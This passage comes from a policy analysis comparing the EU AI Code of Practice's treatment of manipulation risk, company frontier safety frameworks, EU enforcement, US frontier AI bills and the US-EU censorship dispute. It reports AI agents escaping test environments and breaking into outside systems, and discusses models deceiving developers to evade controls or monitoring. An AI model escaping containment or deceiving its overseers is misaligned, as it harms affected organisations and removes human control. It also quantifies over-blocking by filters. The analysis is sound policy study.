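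If the company finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding as planned. The company must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

### Where content enters

Commitment 5 is the first part of the procedure that might require the company to change the model's answers. Measure 5.1 calls for "appropriate" safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. It gives eight kinds of example, including filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, releasing it in stages, limiting access to vetted users, and giving other firms tools to reduce the risk. The company chooses which safeguards to use and may use ones that aren't among the examples.

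Refusals would be a poor choice in the scenario with 5,000 fake accounts. The agency needs friendly, well-informed messages, and most of them would be unobjectionable on their own. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a party volunteer who wanted help with a letter to the neighbours. Checks on bulk users, or on accounts that behave as a coordinated group, would address the operation more directly and depend less on the content of the messages. They would also reduce privacy, since the company has to watch how people use the service.

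Commitment 7 requires the company to give the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Measure 7.1 also requires a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. It must cover the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message).

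The Code requires companies to list the topics their models refuse, but it does not name any topic that a model must refuse. A company whose model answers every political question could say so. Still, the list gives officials a company's content policy in a convenient form. Officials receive the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if they accept an interim version. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. An official who thought the list was too short could press the company to extend it, and outsiders might never learn of the exchange. Publishing the lists and any comments the AI Office makes on them would be an easy way to guard against this.

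The company decides what to filter, but a regulator can dispute the decision and penalise the company if it finds the safeguards inadequate. The company can challenge a penalty in the EU's courts. The regulator has less control than a state censor would, but companies still have a reason to block too much, because they risk a heavy fine for letting a manipulation campaign through and the Code attaches no comparable penalty to refusing lawful requests.

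Over-blocking can be severe even with a good filter, because hostile requests are rare. If 100 out of every million requests for political writing come from covert operations, a filter that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly stops 2 percent of the rest would block 95 hostile requests and 19,998 lawful ones, or about 210 lawful requests for each hostile one. The company must describe in its Model Report how well its safeguards work and what their limitations are, but no measure in the chapter specifically requires it to report how many legitimate requests they block. Adding that figure would be a simple improvement.

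Several things limit the incentive to over-block. Customers dislike refusals and can move to a competitor. The chapter's introductory recitals favour targeted safeguards that preserve a model's beneficial abilities, and the Code's examples of risks include risks to freedom of expression. The incentive also becomes strong only when a company concludes that its model has reached a tier that calls for safeguards, and a company without tiers can hardly reach that conclusion.

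### Which companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). That chapter contains the manipulation entry, so xAI accepted this part of the Code voluntarily, even though Musk is a prominent critic of European speech rules.

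By refusing to sign, Meta gave up the legal certainty that signatories get. Companies face less pressure over older models, because the Act gives them until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the year before enforcement began as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. That period is over, so the companies' published frameworks are now a fair test of whether the tier requirement has had any effect.

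### What the companies' frameworks contain

**Google DeepMind** published a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, two months after the final Code came out (Google DeepMind, 2025). In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

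The framework measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. This baseline is stricter than the AI Act's comparison with less advanced models, because many small improvements would add up to a large one. The framework is less strict at a later stage, when Google judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. Google may then consider that a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

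It is doubtful that the threshold is measurable in the Code's sense, since "substantially" has no number attached, though the company's experiments with participants could supply one. Version 3.1 also added a lower level for chemical and biological threats, intended to catch significant harm that falls short of severe, but manipulation has no such level. The framework also recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that crosses the manipulation threshold, partly because Google expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That expectation may hold for a gradual loss of trust in institutions, but it fits badly with an operation in the last two weeks of an election campaign, when there is little time for any defence. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement overall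 but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction before the Code was final. In 2023, the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three categories, none of them persuasion. Fortune (2025) quoted an AI safety researcher from outside the company who thought it reasonable to address malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He argued that the risk is hard to test before release and more amorphous than help with weapons or cyberattacks. Fortune also reported that some members of the European Parliament worried that the spring draft of the Code had downgraded manipulation too.

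Three months later, the final Code kept manipulation on the compulsory list, and OpenAI signed the Code. OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties under both California's law and the Code. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives election interference as an example. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. For manipulation, it has a short paragraph with no tiers instead of a table. In that paragraph, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that "this risk tier" may change substantially.

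According to the same document, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. This appears to fall short of the Code, since Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for each systemic risk and Measure 4.1 requires tiers. The published text is a summary, and the full framework that goes to the AI Office may contain more. But OpenAI would have little reason to describe its work as early-stage if it had already worked out tiers for manipulation.

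OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before it. This has some merit, since a laboratory test cannot show that 5,000 accounts belong to the same agency. Hugging Face made a similar point during the drafting, objecting that manipulation depends too much on context. However, the Code already requires monitoring after release, in addition to the tiers. Monitoring also tends to find an operation after it has begun, and it works poorly for a model that anyone can download and run privately. OpenAI's argument is a good reason to put more effort into monitoring, but not a reason for a company to have no threshold at all.

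**Anthropic** also divides the subject between two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's own rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. According to Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments, the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and the other risks in the Code under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It presented that framework as its response to California's law, which does not require companies to assess manipulation.

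**xAI** names manipulation as one of four primary risks in its framework, which took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). A footnote credits the Code for the terminology, though the description of the risk matches Google's almost word for word. The framework has a section on how the company addresses each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. The company says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the document does not set out tiers for any of the four. The most closely related material is under loss of control, where xAI describes training its models against deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

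**Microsoft** is the clearest evidence that the Code changed companies' written policies. It added manipulation to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February, and the change log lists the Code and the laws of New York and California as reasons for the update. Of these, only the Code names manipulation. The framework sets four risk levels each for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. For manipulation and loss of control, Microsoft says it is still researching how to test models and what level of risk to accept. Its early screening covers abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and only models that do well on these are studied further, so it might miss a model that is unusually persuasive but otherwise unremarkable.

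The Code has thus led these companies to put manipulation on their lists, including two that leave it out of their own main safety policies. OpenAI still describes its Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The Code has had much less success in getting companies to define tiers. The requirement is not obscure. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework based on the Code in which each systemic risk has tiers defined by model capabilities. Part of the reason is surely that the science is young, as several of the companies, to their credit, openly admit. But the Code's drafters knew that manipulation was hard to measure and required tiers for it anyway.

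In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was responding to a containment problem, not to concerns about persuasion.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had the power to demand information, inspect models, order recalls and impose fines. Its first known use of these powers concerned AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information.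 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these requests as the first test of the rules.

The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing.

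Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also reports a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The possible charge is failing to assess risks during internal research.

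None of the reported inquiries concerns manipulation, though two of Virkkunen's topics bear on it indirectly. OpenAI relies on monitoring to control influence operations, so its replies on how it monitors use could show the AI Office how well that control works. No report suggests that officials have asked any company about manipulation tiers, lists of refused topics or a model's political answers.

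The Commission's choice of a first case is easy to understand, because a company usually finds out when an agent has broken into its systems and can complain, while people whom a chatbot has covertly manipulated don't know there is anything to report. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents reflect the same difference. An AI company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code does not list election interference separately. The company would have to report it within 15 days if it infringed EU law protecting fundamental rights, but would first have to notice the interference.

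The research exemption would matter less in a manipulation case, because the harm would normally come from a model already on the market. The AI Office could also begin before any incident by asking each signatory for its manipulation tiers and the evidence behind them. It would not need to judge any statement a model had made. A missing tier would not in itself break the law, but the company would have to show that it had assessed the risk adequately in some other way.

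## How US frontier AI bills define catastrophic risk

The US bills define catastrophic risk much more tightly than Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk. An assessor applying the AI Act has to judge whether an effect on society is significant. Under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, the assessor first counts deaths, injuries and dollars, then checks whether the model did one of the things on a short list. The first step excludes most of what people fear from political manipulation.

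### The parts of the definition

The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property lost or damaged. Property can be intangible, so trade secrets and money in a bank account should count, but "the loss of value of equity" does not. Shares are themselves intangible property, so stealing $1.1 billion of them from brokerage accounts would count as a loss of property, even though a panic that made the same shares worthless would not.

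The harm must also arise from a single incident. The bill's list of definitions does not include "incident", which matters because harm from conversation tends to build up across many people and many months, and a decline in trust in elections is even slower. If a companion chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users over a year, a court would probably treat them as 60 separate incidents, each with one death and far below the threshold.

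The causal test requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause, or even the main one, so a developer cannot dismiss the risk of a biological weapon by arguing that a terrorist would still have to do the laboratory work.

Finally, the incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

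1. It gives help in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available.
2. It acts with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining property by lying.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

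Deaths caused in any other way do not qualify, however many there are. Suppose a group used a model to write thousands of personal messages that persuaded people to stay in a flood zone, and 300 of them drowned. The definition would not cover these deaths, because the model gave no help with a weapon, acted under human direction and did not escape anyone's control. The result might be different if the model had acted alone. A person who persuades someone else to kill can be guilty of murder as an accomplice, and a model that did the same unprompted might come under the second item.

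The bill then excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, but not of a state or a foreign power. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which seems only to repeat the causal test.

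### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

The wording goes back to SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the definition as of June 2024, when the bill used the term "critical harm". The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives the wording of Wiener's next bill shortly before Newsom signed it.

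| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Mass casualties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Same as SB 53 |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Number of incidents | One, or several related ones, for cyberattacks | One | One |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help with such a weapon | Help that is not publicly available, with such a weapon or a cyber weapon |
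| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | On any target, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Same as SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
| Other crimes by a model acting alone | Any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Same as SB 53 |
| Evading control | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Other harms | Grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity | None | None |

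The final entry in SB 1047's list of harms was the only provision in these bills that could have covered a stolen election. A lawyer could have argued that covertly deciding who governs California was a grave harm to public security, comparable in severity to mass casualties. A court might well have disagreed, since everything else on the list involved weapons, cyberattacks or violent crime. SB 53 has no provision that would support the argument.

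Other changes widened the definition. SB 1047 counted a cyberattack only if it was on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, whereas SB 53 counts an attack on any target if an unsupervised model carries it out and it does enough damage. SB 53 also added models that evade control.

The test in the June 2024 text was whether a model's conduct would be a felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state", so an assessor could assume intent. The later texts drop that phrase, and the test is only whether the conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it. Murder normally requires intent or extreme recklessness, and the bills do not explain how to apply that requirement to software.

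SB 53 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to the committee, legislators amended it to address opponents' concerns. They added the exemptions for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and lost equity value, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies. None of the amendments the committee listed removed a reference to manipulation.

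Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, calls the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk identical. An earlier version of the RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. This would have given developers a strong defence whenever a criminal misused a model. The amended Act replaced both phrases with a requirement of material contribution. The two laws still differ on other points, such as the deadline for reporting most serious incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same kinds of risk as both laws.

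The FRONTIER Act's main change is to add cyber weapons. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover a criminal who got a model to write malware and then launched the attack themselves. The federal text would cover the model's help in writing the malware, but it does not define "cyber weapon", so a court might have to decide whether ordinary ransomware is one.

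The bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available". This changes the test from how good the help is to whether someone could get it elsewhere. A fairly simple but unpublished tip could meet the new test but fail the old one. Patient coaching based on published textbooks is harder to classify, because it would be expert-level but the developer would argue that everything in it was already public.

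California requires developers to report theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The federal FRONTIER Act would remove that condition.

### Four cases under the two definitions

For each event, the table shows whether a developer would have to look for the risk in advance under the American definition, as worded in the FRONTIER Act, and whether it would have to under the EU's Code of Practice.

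| Case | US definition | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| A covert AI campaign before an election | Not covered: no deaths or lost property, and no listed conduct | Covered as harmful manipulation |
| An AI fraud that takes over $1 billion | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the thefts are a single incident | Probably covered as harmful manipulation if it targets a large population |
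| A model that deceives plant operators and causes 60 deaths | Covered if the model evaded the operators' control, or did what would be murder or assault in a person | Covered as loss of control, whatever the number of deaths |
| A false rumour that wipes out share values | Not covered: lost equity value does not count, and spreading a rumour is not listed conduct | Probably covered as harmful manipulation if it is deliberate and aimed at investors in general |

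An election influence campaign would fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. A foreign agency using a model and 5,000 fake accounts could decide who becomes president without injuring anyone or taking any property. If riots after the result killed 60 people, the harm would be large enough, but the definition still wouldn't apply because the agency was directing the model. A campaign that the model ran by itself would also be excluded, because influencing votes is not a cyberattack or any of the four crimes in the definition. A developer could therefore comply fully with the bill without testing its models for election manipulation.

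Whether the fraud meets the US bills' definition of catastrophic risk depends on how the money was taken. An agent that tricked one bank's treasury department into transferring $1.2 billion would clearly meet it, provided no person was directing the agent. If the agent took $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total would be the same, but a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 200,000. If gang members supervised the agent's conversations, the definition would not apply, however much they stole.

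The Code's manipulation entry is better suited to a fraud on the public, and the American text to a single enormous theft. The Code's entry refers to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. Two hundred thousand victims seem to count as a large population, but a single treasury clerk does not obviously count as a high-stakes decision-maker. Both readings are less certain because the drafters removed fraud from the entry before the final version.

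Whether the plant case meets the definition depends on why the operators believed the model. If the model hid a fault so that they would not shut it down, it evaded its users' control, and 60 deaths are enough to qualify. The second item on the American list might also apply, but only if one can attribute intent to a model. A model that reported a safe pressure by mistake would probably fall outside the definition, even with the same 60 deaths.

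**A false rumour** that cut 5 percent from the value of a $40 billion company would cost its shareholders $2 billion, but none of that would count towards the American threshold, which excludes lost equity value. If the rumour started a bank run, depositors might also lose money, which would be a loss of property. The case would still fall outside the definition, because causing people to lose money this way is not theft. Under the Code, the model's provider would have to consider whether the rumour was part of a plan. A rumour that the model invented by accident would lack the strategic element, and could enter the assessment only through the Code's wider examples, which include false content.

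The US bills therefore cover some deception. It counts when a model acting on its own lies to obtain $1 billion in property, or lies to its users and causes enough deaths. The FRONTIER Act also requires a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. This duty would not apply to a model that deceived a million voters.

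### Whether the bills are neutral about speech

These bills are "speech-neutral" in that their duties depend on physical or financial damage, not on what people come to believe. An assessor never has to decide whether a political message is true or fair, or whether it changed anyone's mind. This is an advantage over the Code, whose manipulation entry depends on the undefined word "distortion".

The bills cover some speech, so the label would be misleading if it suggested otherwise. The first item on the list applies to a model that explains how to produce a nerve agent, even though the model only outputs text. The bill's exclusion for "information that a frontier model outputs" confirms this, because it would be pointless if the definition never covered information. The definition also covers theft by false pretense, which consists largely of lies, and extortion, which consists of threats.

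The bills can also affect what models say before any damage occurs, because the duties apply to foreseeable risks. A developer worried about biological weapons will probably train its model to refuse some questions about pathogens, and the model will then refuse some lawful questions from students or vaccine researchers. Over-blocking is therefore a problem under the US bills as well as under the Code, though on different subjects. Refusing a question about viruses is less likely to start a political row than refusing one about immigration.

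The US bills and the EU Code both require a company to work out what its model's words could lead to. Under the US bills, those words matter only if they could lead to death, injury or loss of property, whereas under the Code a changed belief can be enough. American courts would give that difference great constitutional weight. Physical harm and property loss are much easier to verify than a changed belief, but limiting the definition to them also lets a developer ignore any other influence, however large or covert.

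### The reasons given for the scope

Sponsors, committees and California's governor have given several reasons for keeping these laws narrow. Few of them bear directly on manipulation.

The Assembly committee defended SB 1047 on the grounds that it would keep models off the market only in extreme cases involving mass casualties or massive economic damage. The committee called this the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. It knew of concerns about manipulation, since its analysis opens with a letter from current and former AI company employees that lists manipulation among the technology's serious risks.

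In the parts of his veto message that the committee later quoted, Newsom mostly objected to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He warned of a "false sense of security" and wanted any California law to rest on empirical evidence. He did not say in those passages that the list of harms was too long or too short.

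He then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which recommended that lawmakers focus on "marginal risk", the risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee gave this idea as the basis for SB 53's definition. It reasoned that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The committee believed that each kind of conduct on the list would once have required expert knowledge.

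The same analysis contains a fairly strong case for putting manipulation on the list. Its account of malicious uses begins with propaganda. The committee cites research in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, particularly when given personal information about the person they were talking to. It describes an experiment in which researchers secretly placed bots on Reddit to change users' minds on contentious subjects, with one bot posing as a Black man who criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. The committee writes that such exploitation at scale "could undermine democratic institutions". It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Hendrycks warns that the AI systems people use most might almost entirely determine their beliefs.

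In discussing the bill's scope, the committee explains why the three kinds of conduct are included but does not return to manipulation. Applying the marginal-risk test to the committee's own evidence doesn't settle the matter without experiments. A model does seem to add some risk, because it can hold a private conversation with each voter and adjust its approach to the replies, which a search engine cannot do. But persuasion has never required rare expertise the way virology does, so a model may mainly increase the amount of it.

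California's test is also very close to the one that Hacker and colleagues find in the AI Act, which compares the level of risk with and without the most advanced models. Because the two are so similar, the choice of test alone cannot explain why only the EU's list of risks includes manipulation.

In a background paper for a legislative hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but possibly catastrophic or even existential. This suggests another possible argument for a high threshold. If the evidence for a harm is thin, its size has to justify the law, and a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion is a simple way to require size. The argument is a reasonable one for having a threshold, but it does not show that deaths and monetary losses are the only things worth measuring.

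The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also call it targeted, meaning that it covers only certain companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that the bill focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praises it for concentrating on a handful of firms. These are reasons to exempt small companies, and they would apply equally to a bill that included manipulation.

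Safety advocates have criticised the federal proposals too, mainly for being too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the June draft, which led to the FRONTIER Act, did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". A stronger regulator alone would not help with manipulation. If Congress let an agency block any model that posed a catastrophic risk but kept the July definition, the agency would still have no grounds to act on a threat to an election.

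### Proposals in Congress in December 2026

Other serious federal proposals have now joined the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined Trahan's revision, although the two are still talking.

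The bills differ in how much power they would give the government. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them, and would require models to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

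The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says unchecked AI threatens public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and "the systems we all depend on". The last phrase could include elections, but it is not a legal definition. Standards that officials write and revise could in principle expand to new risks more easily than a fixed list of conduct, though how far would depend on the purposes that Congress wrote into the law.

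One part of the SAFE AI Act could affect manipulation without naming it. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would let a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Officials could impose such a limit without defining manipulation, and it would slow the growth of persuasive ability. But it would also slow the growth of every other capability, so it would be a very imprecise way to protect an election.

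While Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune negotiated a safety bill, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senator Bernie Sanders had gone much further in September with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

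An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines risk more broadly than the FRONTIER Act does. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a system would have to satisfy a Department of Energy testing programme before its developer could sell it across state lines. The programme would include outside evaluations and attempts to find the system's weaknesses.

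The central term in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, the risk that an adversary will turn a system into a weapon, and threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure. It also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties", which requires neither deaths nor a dollar amount of damage. A covert campaign that deprived millions of people of an honest election could plausibly qualify. So could many other things, since the phrase is at least as vague as the Code's "distortion", and people of different parties would disagree about which liberties AI was eroding. A federal bill can therefore cover harms other than deaths and financial losses, but this one offers little help in defining manipulation precisely.

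States may have more room to act than the July bill would have left them. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to add safeguards. If one of these bills passed as written, a state could probably require developers to assess manipulation without conflicting with it, though the requirement would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

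## US charges that EU digital rules are censorship

While American lawmakers were developing bills on frontier AI, members of the Trump administration and House Republicans were accusing the EU of censoring Americans. The bills' sponsors did not mention this dispute in their stated reasons for keeping the scope narrow, but anyone who proposed an American duty to assess manipulation would have to answer the same accusation. Nearly all of the criticism concerns the DSA, so it also matters how much of it applies to AI models.

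### From the Paris speech to the visa ruling

Vice President JD Vance made the charge at two conferences in February 2025. In a speech to heads of government, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he attacked the DSA's rules on "taking down content and policing so-called misinformation". He accepted that the internet should be safe for children, but said that stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation was quite different.

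His speech in Germany three days later, *Remarks by the Vice President at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), was harsher but less specific. He called EU commissioners "commissars" and claimed that they planned to shut down social media during unrest as soon as they saw hateful content. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW rated this claim misleading. Several of his other examples, such as a British prosecution for silent prayer near an abortion clinic, had nothing to do with EU law. He also criticised Romania, where the Constitutional Court had annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services alleged a covert Russian campaign on TikTok. Vance argued that a democracy "wasn't very strong to begin with" if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy it.

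That remark is the part of the two speeches most directly relevant to manipulation, because in it Vance questions whether covert influence is dangerous enough to justify official action. But he was talking about cheap advertisements. In Paris he had warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to create propaganda that undermines other countries' security, and he promised to block such efforts. He evidently thinks AI propaganda can be a serious threat, at least when a hostile state is behind it.

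Secretary of State Marco Rubio then issued an *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (2025) on 28 May. The policy's targets included officials who demand that American platforms "adopt global content moderation policies", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans*.

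In July, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), which drew on documents the Committee had subpoenaed from technology companies. A hearing of more than five hours followed on 3 September. A commentary from the University of Luxembourg describes these steps as the most important in the dispute because they turned complaints by individuals and lobbyists into a formal government inquiry.

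Between the report and the hearing, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the federal consumer-protection agency, the FTC, wrote to technology companies about the DSA and two British laws. He warned that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could break US law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. He reasoned that American customers do not expect a foreign power's rules to apply to them, so a company that applies those rules without telling them may be deceiving them. He invited the companies to meet his office and explain how they would comply. A company could therefore face a US case over steps it took against a risk to avoid a European fine.

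On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, and on 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. China Daily's *EU slams US travel bans on Europeans over tech regulations* (2025) names them as Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the DSA; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German organisation HateAid; and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index. The department used a provision that excludes foreigners whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for alleged censorship*. Rubio said the bans were a response to European "ideologues" who had coerced American platforms into punishing American viewpoints, according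 to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

Only Breton had held regulatory power. The other four lead private organisations, which can report posts and publish criticism but cannot order a platform to remove anything. HateAid comes closest, since Germany has made it a "trusted flagger", so platforms must handle its reports of illegal content first. The European Commission (2025) strongly condemned the bans and asserted a sovereign right to regulate economic activity in the EU.

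House Republicans followed up in February 2026 with a longer report, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). That month the administration launched freedom.gov, which the Daily Caller News Foundation reported was a portal for viewing content that European countries block.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of academics, journalists and civil-society groups, sued over the visa policy in March 2026. Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) reports that the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the coalition had suffered no injury. The most recent major step is Judge James Boasberg's opinion of 14 July on the coalition's request for a preliminary injunction, *CITR v Rubio* (2026). By then, according to *Trump cannot use immigration law to silence technology researchers*,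 by the coalition's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, the government had extended the policy to permanent residents, who could face deportation for work on disinformation.

Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026), an account openly hostile to the policy, quotes the opinion at length. Boasberg held that the First Amendment protects the coalition's research, reporting and lobbying. He answered the government's argument about injury with evidence of self-censorship. One member had stopped travelling abroad and now worked for the coalition only behind the scenes. A British academic at Notre Dame had begun to censor her own writing and to weigh speaking invitations against the risk of deportation. Techdirt describes the ruling as a finding of viewpoint discrimination, the kind of speech restriction that American courts tolerate least. The ruling came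 at a preliminary stage and does not finally decide the case. It also does not decide whether the DSA is censorship, since the government could be right about that and still have opposed the law by unconstitutional means.

### Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA

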